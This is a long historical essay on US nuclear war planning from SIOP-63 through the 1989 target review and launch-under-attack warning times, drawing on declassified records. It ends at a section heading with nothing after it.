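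Power met Kennedy the next day. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) reports that the brief surviving record mentions no discussion of the small attack. Power disputed intelligence that the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles. He also recommended striking first if nuclear war became inevitable and the United States had located the key targets. In October Lemnitzer replied to Taylor that SIOP-62 was much better than anything before it, that flexibility was limited because some forces were too vulnerable to hold back, and that SIOP-63 would improve matters. Burr calls this a tacit rejection of Kaysen's idea. Six days after Lemnitzer's reply, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dropped his deadline for settling Berlin's status.

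Kaysen wanted to reduce deaths, but his proposal would also have made it easier to start a nuclear war. A president who would never order SIOP-62 over Berlin might order a raid by 55 bombers if advisers said it would kill half a million people and disarm the enemy. Kennedy was already interested in striking first. In July he had told the chiefs that the critical point was to use nuclear weapons before the other side did, and had asked whether he could decide to do so without the enemy finding out. Former Soviet officers later told interviewers that they had consistently feared an American first strike in a crisis and therefore wanted their own pre-emptive option. A small attack designed to escape detection would have given them more reason to act on doubtful warnings.

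### SIOP-63's tasks and options

In October 1961 McNamara sent the chiefs new guidance for the next plan. Alain Enthoven, an economist in the Pentagon comptroller's office, had written most of it. After discussing it further with McNamara, the chiefs issued the final version on 27 October.

It divided the targets into three tasks, which planners later called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie. Alpha covered forces that could deliver nuclear weapons, such as bomber bases and missile sites, but excluded national military headquarters. Bravo covered other military targets outside major cities, including tactical airfields and transport. Charlie covered military targets inside cities, important industry and government control centres. Under Alpha and Bravo, planners had to limit harm to people and industry.

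The five options combined the tasks as follows.

| Option | When a president might order it | Struck at first | Held back at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Firm warning that an enemy attack is coming | Alpha | Bravo and Charlie |
| II | Firm warning that an enemy attack is coming | Alpha and Bravo | Charlie |
| III | An enemy attack has begun | Alpha | Bravo and Charlie |
| IV | An enemy attack has begun | Alpha and Bravo | Charlie |
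| V | An enemy attack has begun | Alpha, Bravo and Charlie | None of the three tasks |

Options I and II were pre-emptive, which planners defined as launching in response to "unequivocal strategic warning" of a major attack on the United States or its allies. Under Kaysen's proposal, by contrast, the United States would have started the nuclear war after losing a battle on the ground. In practice, the difference depended on how certain the warning was.

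Under any option, a president could withhold attacks on China or on any or all of the satellite countries. The plan could also run with only the alert force, or with only Strategic Air Command and the Polaris submarines. The command's historians counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action. Five options, each with or without China and with or without each of six other countries, would already make 640. But each combination would be made by removing parts from a very large attack.

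The options for restrained retaliation received the least attention. Option III was for an ambiguous attack that seemed limited, the case in which a controlled response would have mattered most. Planners assigned forces to it last, and Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever order it. Under the guidance, planners were to favour option V, the full attack, if the options needed the same forces.

The reserve was also small. It consisted of some of the aircraft assigned to cities, because there were too few missiles to hold any back. The historians describe it only for a war in which the United States struck first. The aircraft would wait if that strike did enough damage to Soviet nuclear forces. A president would therefore have had the best chance of keeping a reserve by attacking first.

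The government has never declassified any version of the SIOP. The released history of SIOP-63 leaves out the number of aim points, most details of each command's forces, and any breakdown of weapons by option. Burr reports that officials could not find the text of Kennedy's briefing on the plan.

### How much more control the new plan gave

Civilians had far more influence over SIOP-63 before it took effect than over its predecessor, but their review of the finished plan was limited. McNamara received a partial briefing in Omaha on 20 June 1962. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Enthoven and a colleague had advised him the day before that there would be "no need for disapproval", because the planners had followed the guidance. During the visit he asked for tables of the weapons, expected damage and casualties for each option by 1 October, two months after the plan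 was due to take effect. Guidance for the next year's plan, SIOP-64, contained only changes that the chiefs called "minor in nature".

In a crisis, a president could now choose which targets to strike as well as when to strike. Kennedy received a briefing on the options on 14 September 1962, a month before the Cuban missile crisis. Lemnitzer suggested keeping the briefing book in the Joint Chiefs' war room, a few minutes from the White House, so that staff could update it. The administration also began fitting electronic locks to some weapons, which helped control who could fire them.

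Stopping an attack became harder as the number of missiles grew, because missiles, unlike bombers, could not turn back. SIOP-62 had 189 ballistic missiles, and by May 1964 the United States had more than 750 available for the plan. But stopping an attack also became easier in one way, because a president who ordered option I could decide afterwards not to release the forces assigned to Bravo and Charlie. Under SIOP-62, according to the aide's summary of Kaysen's memorandum at the National Security Archive, nobody could hold back selected parts of the alert force once it had launched.

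That pause depended on communications that Strategic Air Command's historians expected a nuclear war to seriously damage or destroy. In 1962, the command system probably would not have survived an attack. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* quotes McNamara's argument that it had to survive one if leaders were to choose among several plans.

The choice of which countries to attack could also be lost if commanders could not reach the president. In March 1964 Lyndon Johnson approved instructions, codenamed Furtherance, for commanders who could not reach him or a successor after a surprise attack. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies* (2018) explains that the commanders could attack every communist country allied with Moscow or Beijing, even those that had taken no part.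 Only Yugoslavia was exempt. SIOP-64 already allowed a living president to spare China, but Johnson did not change Furtherance to match until 1968.

### The June 1964 review

McNamara and the Joint Chiefs met Power in Omaha in October 1963. Taylor, by then their chairman, afterwards asked the Joint Staff to review the guidance. The result, Taylor's *Review of the SIOP Guidance* (1964), is the most detailed official account of what the five options were for.

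Option V was meant to destroy the enemy's ability and will to fight and remove it "from the category of a major industrial power". The Joint Staff also discussed what would destroy the Soviet Union and China as "viable" societies. It concluded that strikes on the existing targets would be enough for the Soviet Union. China was harder because 84 percent of its people lived in the countryside. Killing 30 percent of the population, or 212.7 million people, would take an "exorbitant" number of weapons. The Joint Staff considered a lower standard for China, killing 30 percent of city dwellers and destroying half the industrial floor space, and found that option V already met it.

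Damage requirements stayed high. The guidance set a goal of 90 percent for most targets and a ceiling of 95 percent for any one aim point, except for targets with the highest priority. The National Security Archive describes 95 percent as the requirement for Alpha targets, but in the review's wording it is a ceiling with exceptions. The Joint Staff doubted that reaching 95 percent was always worth the weapons it took.

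Taylor had asked whether the plan should have separate options for striking the Soviet Union, China, and targets in Eastern Europe of interest to NATO. The Joint Staff answered that planners could not feasibly produce so many options, and that a president could already attack the Soviet Union or China alone by withholding strikes on the other. It defended the separation of cities from military targets, arguing that hitting both every time would remove selectivity and might guarantee the destruction of American cities. Taylor, however, questioned whether military targets should come first and asked whether planners should put more effort into attacking cities and industry.

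The review has no casualty figures, but other estimates suggest that the separation might have achieved little. In 1962 officials estimated that an American strike without warning on military targets and cities would kill 70 million Soviet citizens. The Defense Department estimated that a strike on military targets alone would kill 55 million if the weapons exploded on the ground, which produces heavy fallout. The two estimates may rest on different assumptions, but 55 million deaths would have given Soviet leaders little reason to believe that the United States was sparing their people. According to one later account, about 80 weapons were assigned to greater Moscow.

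### Why the attack stayed so large

Military resistance probably helps explain why the plan had few options and why planners gave the most restrained form of retaliation the lowest priority. Power had wanted to reuse the old guidance, Lemnitzer disliked the option for limited retaliation, and the chiefs advised against any significant change in SIOP-64. But the Omaha staff did produce the five options it was asked for, and several commanders had complained that SIOP-62 was too destructive.

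The guidance explains more of the plan's size. It required a 90 percent chance of severe damage to bomber bases, missile sites and other nuclear targets. For Charlie, planners had to set aside enough weapons to significantly damage 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. McNamara's office could have lowered these requirements when Enthoven rewrote the guidance, but McNamara accepted a plan built on them.

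Under the guidance, planners also had to achieve as much as possible with the available forces. If more weapons became available, they could raise the expected damage above the required level, so the attack could grow even if nobody changed its objectives. McNamara recommended buying enough missiles to have 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles by mid-1967.

Counterforce also increased the number of targets. An attack on Soviet nuclear forces had to destroy nearly all of them to protect American cities, because a few surviving missiles could kill millions, but it also had to be small enough to persuade Soviet leaders that the war was limited. Kaysen could try to do both with 88 aim points in 1961 because the Soviet Union had so few missiles that could reach the United States. The list of urgent targets grew as the Soviet Union built more missiles.

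By September 1963 senior officials had largely given up on protecting the country with a pre-emptive strike. At a meeting that month, General Leon Johnson, who led a secret study of nuclear war, told Kennedy that nothing could prevent unacceptable damage to the United States. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* describes a consensus at the meeting that a pre-emptive strike would be futile, but the pre-emptive options stayed in the plan.

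McNamara had meanwhile turned to "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy the Soviet government and much of the population and economy. One version of the standard called for destroying 30 percent of the population, half of industrial capacity and 150 cities. He used it to decide how many weapons were enough, and told the president that it did not describe actual targeting. It helped him resist requests for more forces but did not make the attack options smaller.

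McNamara later told his biographer, Deborah Shapley, that he and the president could have improvised, because they knew roughly how to cut back the strikes. The withholds would have let them remove countries or whole categories of target. But to go below option I, they would have needed new instructions for the crews, prepared during the crisis and sent over communication links that might already be failing. He conceded that he "never did modify the SIOP to reflect realistic alternatives". No president formally ordered the Pentagon to prepare much smaller attacks until Richard Nixon signed the directive NSDM-242 in 1974.

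## The search for limited nuclear options, 1969 to 1991

On 27 January 1969, a week after his inauguration, Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, attended a briefing on the SIOP at the Pentagon. Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, writes that both men thought the attack options were not credible as threats and not usable in the crises they expected in Europe, the Middle East and Asia. A White House study from about the same time estimated that American forces could kill 90 million Soviet citizens even after a Soviet first strike.

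In May, aboard the airborne command post, Nixon took part in an exercise that probably rehearsed the SIOP options. His chief of staff, H.R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that it was "pretty scary" and that Nixon obviously worried about the "lightly tossed about millions of deaths". Yet the first war plan to reflect Nixon's wishes, SIOP-5, did not come into force until January 1976, more than a year after he left office.

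### Five options of similar size

The plan that Nixon inherited still used SIOP-63's three tasks: Alpha (nuclear forces), Bravo (other military targets) and Charlie (targets in cities, including industry). Burr gives these approximate figures for 1971:

| When the United States would attack | Tasks | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an expected enemy attack | Alpha | 3,200 | 1,700 |
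| Before an expected enemy attack | Alpha and Bravo | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Before an expected enemy attack | Alpha, Bravo and Charlie | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| In retaliation | Alpha and Bravo | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| In retaliation | Alpha, Bravo and Charlie | 4,000 | 6,400 |

The smallest attack used about three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. Leaving Charlie out of a pre-emptive attack spared 4,300 installations but saved only 700 weapons, partly because many of those installations stood close together. Most of the weapons went to Alpha, nearly two for each installation. According to a White House assessment from the same period, American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear force, so the attack on Alpha would not have greatly reduced the damage to the United States.

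A president who wanted to limit retaliation had less choice than under SIOP-63, which had included retaliation against nuclear forces alone. The 1971 list had no such option. The president could still withhold attacks on whole countries, and could also spare the main command centres in Moscow and Beijing. The Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, written in June 1973, gives a lower but still large figure of 2,500 warheads for the smallest option in recent revisions.

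### White House requests, 1969 to 1971

Kissinger wanted options for nuclear attacks small enough that an opponent would believe a president might order them. In February 1969 he suggested to the National Security Council that the superpowers might use "smaller packages" of weapons instead of launching massive attacks on each other. In May he argued that a limited Soviet attack was possible because nobody could rationally decide to kill 180 million people. R. Jack Smith, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, called such an attack the "least likely contingency".

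In July, Kissinger told Nixon that he wanted "more discriminating options than the present SIOP". But in NSSM 64, the study he then requested from the Pentagon, he asked more generally how American forces could deter and respond to less than all-out attacks, and did not mention the SIOP. According to a later official history, the Pentagon answered that the United States could carry out a preplanned attack well, but that its command centres were neither durable nor capable enough to run a limited nuclear war.

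The Joint Chiefs reported the same year that the SIOP was fine as it was and that changes would weaken it. Kissinger, the president's chief adviser on the subject, wrote "What does this mean?" at the top of the covering memo. In March 1970 he flew to SAC's headquarters for more briefings. Its commander, General Bruce Holloway, reported that the briefings had gone well and that his staff had deliberately not discussed "certain aspects of the SIOP". On the telephone that day, Kissinger sounded doubtful about supposedly limited options that used an "enormous number of missiles".

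Burr (2005), in *The Nixon Administration, the 'Horror Strategy'*, says Defense Department officials doubted that anyone could control escalation, or make the SIOP more flexible without weakening it. But the White House was also responsible for the delay. When Kissinger raised what he called the "horror strategy" in July 1970, Nixon was unenthusiastic about ordering a study. In 1973 Holloway's successor, General John Meyer, said that his staff had looked at some smaller attacks as illustrations but would need a presidential directive to design real ones. In *Nuclear Policy*, his memorandum asking Nixon to sign that directive, Kissinger acknowledged that no president had yet given guidance on how to plan for a nuclear conflict.

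### The Foster panel and NSSM 169

Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, started the work that eventually changed the plan. In early 1972 he asked John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, to lead a panel on whether the war plans could adapt to a crisis. The Pentagon had not released the panel's report when Burr wrote in 2005, but Philip Odeen, a member of Kissinger's staff, summarized its main proposals. The panel proposed that a president have major, selective and limited options, and use the smaller ones to try to stop a war early. If that failed, American forces should aim to reduce the enemy's remaining military power and its ability to recover, instead of simply destroying its people and industry.

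Odeen told Kissinger in January 1973 that the panel had given little detail on the limited and regional options. But he still wanted to move quickly, because nuclear policy "for too long has been out of the President's control". The following month Kissinger ordered a broader study, NSSM 169, also led by Foster, which brought in the State Department and the CIA.

His group concluded that a threat of massive retaliation was believable only as an answer to a massive attack. Like senior officials in 1963, it saw little hope of protecting American cities by attacking Soviet nuclear forces. It proposed instead to limit damage by persuading Soviet leaders to stop, an approach it called "control of escalation".

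According to the Office of the Historian's text, the group wanted presidents to review the plans in peacetime and to help adapt them during a crisis. Presidents and their advisers would take part in exercises with the Joint Chiefs and the commanders. The group also recommended a reserve force that would fire only on the explicit orders of the president and the secretary of defense, or their successors. It expected detailed planning to take about 24 months. Kissinger did not want to lose more time, and in August 1973 he told officials that the chiefs should start "as though the NSDM were approved".

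### NSDM-242 and the employment guidance

In NSDM-242, signed on 17 January 1974, Nixon ordered a "wide range of limited nuclear employment options" and made ending a war early the most important aim in using nuclear weapons. *James Schlesinger's Lifelong Creed of Public Service and the Schlesinger Doctrine* (Payne, 2019) quotes the directive's explanation that such options should show determination to resist aggression "coupled with a desire to exercise restraint". In his memorandum, Kissinger had asked for the first set of options within three months and quarterly reviews after that. The major attacks would remain in the plan in case escalation could not be controlled.

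James Schlesinger, secretary of defense since July 1973, told reporters about the policy a few days before Nixon signed it. Newspapers called it the Schlesinger doctrine. On 3 April 1974 Schlesinger issued the detailed instructions, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974), which divided attacks into four types.

| Type | What it would attack | Who prepared it |
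|---|---|---|
| Major attack option | Most military targets, with or without industry and government | The joint target planning staff in Omaha |
| Selected attack option | Part of the military targets in a major option | The joint target planning staff in Omaha |
| Limited nuclear option | A small number of fixed targets | Regional commanders and SAC |
| Regional nuclear option | Enemy forces attacking in one area, and their support | Usually the commander defending that area |

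Schlesinger gave the guidance to the Joint Chiefs, who added more detailed instructions and sent them to the planners. The staff in Omaha built the major and selected options into the SIOP. The commanders wrote the limited and regional options into their own contingency plans, and the chiefs reviewed them.

The guidance was much more precise about large attacks than small ones. Planners were to aim for at least moderate damage to facilities making up about 70 percent of the Soviet or Chinese "war-supporting economic base", and the required chance of destroying a target could reach 90 percent or more. Schlesinger discussed limited nuclear options only in general terms. Burr suggests this may have been because plausible ones were hard to devise.

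Even a selected option could be enormous. One aimed to neutralise the Soviet nuclear threat to the United States while sparing cities. Its representative targets included intercontinental missile sites, bomber and submarine bases, weapons stores, national command posts, and the sensors and communications links that Soviet leaders would need to launch quickly. A president could withhold attacks on the command posts and warning systems, but had to request this when giving the order.

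### How planners expected a limited option to work

Suppose that a Soviet army has invaded a country that the United States has promised to defend, and is defeating the troops defending it. The president orders nuclear attacks on four airfields that support the invasion, all outside the Soviet Union and away from large towns. The attacks are meant to slow the advance and, more broadly, to change what Soviet leaders expect to gain by continuing.

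The attack needs a boundary that Soviet leaders can recognise. It might be the Soviet border, or a rule that the United States will strike only bases used in the invasion. The 1974 guidance also told planners not to strike Soviet national command posts and warning systems, because Soviet leaders would need them to see that only four weapons were coming, to restrain their own forces and to negotiate.

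The president would keep most American weapons in reserve and threaten targets that Soviet leaders valued more. Planners wanted these forces to have "trans-attack stability", meaning they could be held through a long conflict and still fire when ordered. If the weapons were likely to be destroyed while held back, the pause would become dangerous because the president would be under pressure to use them early.

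The president would then tell Moscow, perhaps over the hotline, what the United States had done and what it wanted, and wait for a response. A Soviet leader might order a ceasefire, continue the invasion, or strike four Western airfields in return. The plan worked only if the Soviet leader believed that more fighting would be too damaging and that stopping would end the American attacks.

The NSSM 169 group acknowledged both assumptions. It wrote that the method might fail if the enemy was willing to accept any losses, or lacked the means to pause and reconsider. It also thought the risks would be higher if the attacks involved many weapons, Soviet or American territory, or long-range nuclear forces.

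The attack also had to be the right size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option* quotes a 1974 memo in which Kissinger found many of the new options "too timid". He thought an attack needed a "decisive military effect" and that a milder one might lead the enemy to persevere or reply in kind. But General Meyer had doubted that the Soviets would regard an attack of more than a few missiles as limited, especially in a crisis. An attack with four weapons might seem limited to them but fail to stop the army, while one with a hundred might stop it and start a much larger war. If both men were right, some crises might have had no suitable size of attack.

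### What the 1977 reviews found

Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977. That spring he asked what US nuclear doctrine was, how the country would fight a limited nuclear war, and whether its command system would survive. The Joint Chiefs answered in May. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, sent a longer report in August, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, summarised the answers for Carter.

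By 1977, commanders had prepared limited options for several regions, and the chiefs had approved a list of options that American forces could carry out. For the first time, one national policy covered both long-range weapons and those based near a possible battlefield. The president could therefore order a much smaller attack than any in the 1971 SIOP.

But the options reflected what the military found easiest to plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Doctrine* (1977) reported that planners had concentrated on supporting regional military campaigns and had made less progress on attacks with political aims. Brown's report explained that planners had good ways to estimate whether an attack would destroy an airfield, but no comparable way to estimate whether it would persuade a government to negotiate. That would depend largely on the particular crisis.

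Officials had also neglected the parts of NSDM-242 that involved the president. Brzezinski wrote in *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine* that the exercises NSDM-242 required "never took place". Carter could choose a limited option, but the people who would have to carry out the rest of the strategy had not practised it with a president. Brown acknowledged that nobody had worked out an acceptable way for the president, diplomats and commanders to act together as events unfolded.

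Brzezinski also called the procedure for a limited nuclear war "not very realistic", because the Soviets said they preferred to attack command and control at the start. A Pentagon paper attached to his memorandum found that even a limited attack aimed at the command system could severely damage it. Carter underlined the passage and wrote "certain target" beside it. The chiefs were confident that the United States could still carry out the SIOP after a major attack, but that did not mean a president could run a limited war, which might require orders, damage reports and negotiations over several days.

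The major attacks had changed much less than their stated purpose. Under NSDM-242 they were supposed to destroy the institutions and resources that the Soviet Union would need to recover, without targeting people as such. But the targets were where most of the people lived, as Brown's report noted, and analysis of the first SIOP written under the new rules found that it would reduce expected Soviet deaths by only about two percent. If the baseline was the 82 million deaths that planners had estimated in 1972 for an all-out war, the reduction was fewer than two million.

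Brown and the chiefs recommended keeping NSDM-242. Turning a new policy into a SIOP would take two years or more, and cancelling the old one would leave planners without presidential guidance in the meantime. Carter agreed to a visit to Omaha. He also agreed to a briefing on the limited options, writing "do so soon" in the margin.

### Presidential Directive 59

Brown then began another review of targeting. In January 1979 he publicly named the developing policy the "countervailing strategy". It aimed to convince Soviet leaders that they could not achieve anything they would recognise as victory at any level of nuclear war. According to a memorandum in the National Security Archive, Brown personally edited the text of a directive to replace NSDM-242. Carter signed the new directive as Presidential Directive 59 in July 1980.

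PD-59 kept the idea of limited options but called for a greater ability to devise them during a war. Planners would use new intelligence to find targets, assess the results of strikes and plan again. That required command posts, communications and forces that could last through a long conflict. Carter also wanted more emphasis on attacking Soviet military forces and the leadership's means of control. Burr notes that the administration's new guidance put less emphasis on the complex task of destroying the resources needed for economic recovery.

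These changes reduced planners' need to anticipate each crisis but made a limited war depend more on the equipment that the 1977 reviews had found vulnerable. PD-59 also increased the tension between threatening Soviet leaders and leaving them able to negotiate. Planners could try to resolve it by withholding attacks on command posts until late in a war, but only if the president could still control the timing.

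In 1981, Ronald Reagan replaced PD-59 with NSDD-13, which largely kept the earlier directive's approach. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) describes both directives as attempts to give top-level direction to targeting. It was hard to judge from the directives alone whether planners followed that direction.

### What civilians found in the target list

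In 1989 Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense under George H.W. Bush, supported a civilian review that examined the targets and weapons as well as the guidance. Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official, led it with a small staff. Fred Kaplan, who interviewed participants for his book *The Bomb* (2020), recounts that the planners had assigned 69 weapons to a single missile-defence radar near Moscow and nearly 700 to the Moscow area as a whole.

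Miller's team also found that planners had taken broad instructions much further than civilians had intended. To defeat a Soviet tank army, they would attack the army itself, the factory that built the tanks, the steel mill that supplied the factory, and the sources of the mill's ore. Each target had some connection to the guidance, but the army would have won or lost its battle long before a loss of ore could affect it.

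According to Kaplan, the Omaha staff had effectively started with the number of weapons available and found targets for them, instead of calculating how many weapons the president's aims required. The pressure to find targets for available weapons had also enlarged the attacks planned under McNamara.

Ordinary planning rules could lead to assigning even 69 weapons to one radar. Suppose planners assumed that missile defences would stop so many warheads that each had a one-in-20 chance of destroying the radar. They would need 45 warheads for a 90 percent chance of success, and 69 would raise it to about 97 percent. The calculation might be correct, but a president could not use it to judge whether destroying that radar was worth dozens of nuclear explosions around Moscow, or whether a different form of attack would make destroying it unnecessary.

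The review roughly halved the number of weapons planners said they needed. General Lee Butler, who took command of SAC in January 1991, went through the targets himself and removed many. Some of the reduction would probably have happened anyway, because communist governments in Eastern Europe had fallen and the Warsaw Pact was breaking up. But those events do not explain the 69 weapons assigned to one radar, which Miller's team could question only because it had seen the assignments.

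The review also showed the limits of the earlier reforms. Nixon, Carter and Reagan had each changed the plan's stated purpose, and their officials had written increasingly detailed guidance. But planners could follow that guidance and still produce an attack far larger than the officials expected.

### The dispute over controlling a nuclear war

Schlesinger made the public case for limited options in his annual report of March 1974. He argued that a president needed choices "other than suicide or surrender", a phrase he traced to Kennedy. Without them, if the Soviet Union attacked a few military bases, the United States could either do nothing or destroy Soviet cities and lose its own in return. Soviet leaders might doubt that any president would choose the second course, and Schlesinger wrote that Americans themselves found it "difficult to believe", according to excerpts in Air & Space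 Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006).

A threat of a smaller response would be easier to believe because carrying it out would not immediately mean national suicide. According to Payne, Schlesinger wanted options that used as few as a "handful" of weapons. If deterrence failed, he would try to protect American cities by keeping Soviet cities under threat, as McNamara's advisers had proposed. Schlesinger rejected the charge that this approach made nuclear war more attractive, writing that prepared options "discourage it".

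Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, disputed the practicality of limited nuclear war in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981). He argued that radars, command posts and communications were much easier to destroy than the weapons they controlled, and that nuclear explosions could also disrupt links that nobody had targeted. In his view, leaders might begin with a small attack but would soon lose the information and communications they needed to keep it small, especially if Soviet forces attacked the command system early.

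Defenders of limited options replied that the United States could build stronger communications, and that both sides would have a reason to spare each other's command posts if they wanted the war to end. PD-59 and later spending on command systems followed the first argument. But better American equipment could not make Soviet commanders show restraint, and Soviet leaders might cut American communications precisely because they expected a large attack to follow. The 1977 reviews strongly support Ball on the condition of the system at that time, but they do not prove that every limited exchange would have destroyed it.

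Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, questioned whether limited options would give either side a useful advantage. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) he argued that each country could destroy the other whatever happened in the early stages of a war, so a side that was losing a limited exchange could threaten to escalate. He concluded that the outcome would depend mainly on which side cared more and would take more risk, and that the United States did not need to match every Soviet option to deter an attack.

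This disagreement was partly about what makes a nuclear threat believable. Schlesinger thought a president needed an attack plan that would make sense to carry out, which implied that poor control weakened deterrence. Jervis thought Soviet leaders already had a strong reason not to start fighting, because any fighting might get out of control. In his view, some uncertainty about control was unavoidable and helped to deter both sides, although it would make a war more terrible if one began.

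Others feared that small options would make leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons. In December 1973, State Department planning staff members warned Kissinger about relying too much on nuclear forces and becoming overconfident about escalation in many kinds of crisis. He replied, "Good paper though I disagree with much of it." The government's own work gave the concern some basis. The NSSM 169 group, which had studied cases in which the United States might use nuclear weapons first, wrote that limited first use might sometimes be the best course "in the face of grim alternatives".

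Suppose that without limited options a serious crisis has a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, and that any use has a 90 percent chance of growing into all-out war. If the options raise the chance of use to 2 percent, they must cut the chance of escalation to below 45 percent to make all-out war less likely. But if they deter Soviet attacks, as Schlesinger expected, the chance of nuclear use might fall instead. Critics and defenders could therefore agree that a small attack was less destructive than a large one but disagree about whether planning for it made the country safer.

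Soviet intentions were central to both sides' arguments, but American officials knew little about them. In August 1974 a CIA study concluded that the Soviet Union would probably develop some ability to fight a limited nuclear war in Europe or against China, but was less likely to adopt limited use between the superpowers' homelands. Three years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that there was "no hard evidence to support or deny" the assumption that Soviet doctrine included limited use or would adapt to it. They still considered controlling escalation the most promising way to reduce damage. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, had earlier suggested that Soviet leaders might escalate because they misunderstood American actions, even if they wanted restraint.

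General Richard Yudkin of the Air Force was more hopeful. In 1969 he acknowledged that using some nuclear weapons would create pressure for an all-out attack, but believed that the pressure against one would remain stronger on both sides. Eight years later, Brown's report argued more modestly that even if the chance of controlling a war was low, the stakes were high enough to justify some attempt unless there was a clearly better approach. This is a good reason to give a president a way to stop after a small Soviet attack, but a weaker reason to start using nuclear weapons, because a president who has not yet used them can still try to avoid escalation by not using them.

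Payne credits the Schlesinger doctrine with contributing to the peaceful end of the Cold War. The absence of a Soviet attack is consistent with that view, but also with Jervis's and with the possibility that Soviet leaders never intended to attack. There is no way to test what would have happened without limited options. *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options*, a recent essay, proposes similar limited options to deter China, but notes that the United States now has far fewer weapons to set aside for them.

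Some parts of the dispute could be tested. Engineers could measure how well communication links withstood nuclear effects, exercises could show whether a president received usable advice in time, and civilians could compare the target list with the guidance, as Miller's team eventually did. The Pentagon also ran two series of war simulations in the 1970s, set in the Middle East and northeast Asia. Most participants found them useful for understanding the decisions involved, but the simulations were less conclusive because the players knew that no real cities were at risk. Soviet documents could show what planners in Moscow had prepared, but not whether a Soviet leader would have followed those plans after the first explosion. Brown's report called the question of how far limited attacks could influence Soviet actions in a nuclear war "perhaps unanswerable".

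## Warning time and the study of command and control, 1979 to 1993

Planners designed the limited options of the 1970s for a president with hours or days to choose an attack, watch the result and choose again, but in the same years they prepared for a president with only minutes. By autumn 1979 the SIOP included an option for launch under attack, firing missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, wanted the option so that Soviet leaders could no longer count on destroying American missiles in their silos. According to the National Security Archive, he first supported an attack by land-based missiles alone, but Strategic Air Command (SAC) convinced him that the SIOP's objectives also required bombers and submarine missiles.

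### From detection to order

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes how the warning system would have used the roughly 30 minutes of a Soviet land-based missile's flight. Satellites would have detected the heat of the rocket motors shortly after launch, and radars in the far north would later have tracked the missiles themselves. The system used both because something else that gives off heat like a rocket is unlikely to look like one on radar too.

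Most of the data went to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado that assessed warnings. NORAD passed its results to SAC in Nebraska, to the Pentagon's command centre and to a backup centre in Maryland. Duty officers at these four posts first held a "missile display conference" to decide whether the signals came from a real threat. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a "threat assessment conference" would bring in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The president would join only if the officers called a "missile attack conference", which they had never done as of October 1980.

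Figures from several documents give a rough timetable:

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Soviet missiles leave their silos |
| Soon after | Satellites detect the launch |
| 15 | Northern radars confirm it |
| 21 | Officers finish assessing the warning |
| 23 | Last moment for the president's order |
| 30 | The first warheads land |

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says the northern radars gave about 15 minutes' warning. The six minutes for assessment is roughly how long officers needed during a false alarm in November 1979. The deadline follows from a 1975 RAND report, which estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

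This leaves the president two minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of prompt launch, estimated roughly six in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. Officers could give a president more time by reaching a judgment before the radars confirmed the launch, but they would then lose their best check on the satellite warning.

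Missiles from nearby submarines would leave even less time. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit, which led to a false report of such a launch. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". By RAND's estimate, that was too little time to get a Minuteman missile safely away.

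A longer list of attack options would not help a president in this position. If an adviser needs 30 seconds to describe each option, two minutes is enough for four descriptions and no questions. Whoever picks those four has then made much of the choice. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, predicts that a president would rely most on preplanned options when time is shortest. Lemnitzer's 1961 objection also still applies to limited options, because better sensors can count the missiles in the air but cannot show whether more will follow.

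Chambers and colleagues argue that there would usually be little pressure to launch at once, because the loss of a few silos would leave hundreds of other missiles and the submarines at sea. They think the pressure would be severe only if a massive attack seemed likely to destroy most of the land-based missiles or the command system. They still recommend keeping the ability to launch promptly, because an enemy who cannot be sure of catching the missiles in their silos has less reason to attack.

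Odom wanted the Carter administration to cancel the option. In an autumn 1979 memorandum, published by the National Security Archive, he argued that leaders could not rely on the sensors to establish whether an attack on the land-based missiles was under way. He added that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and that their explosions could destroy American warheads that arrived later. Another critic within the administration accepted that a president was capable of deciding that quickly, but thought that American policy should not require it. The option remained, and in NSDD-13 Ronald Reagan directed that the United States should not rely on launching on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but should keep Soviet planners uncertain about what it would do. To maintain that uncertainty, crews had to stay ready to launch within minutes, whatever the president privately intended.

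### The American false alarms

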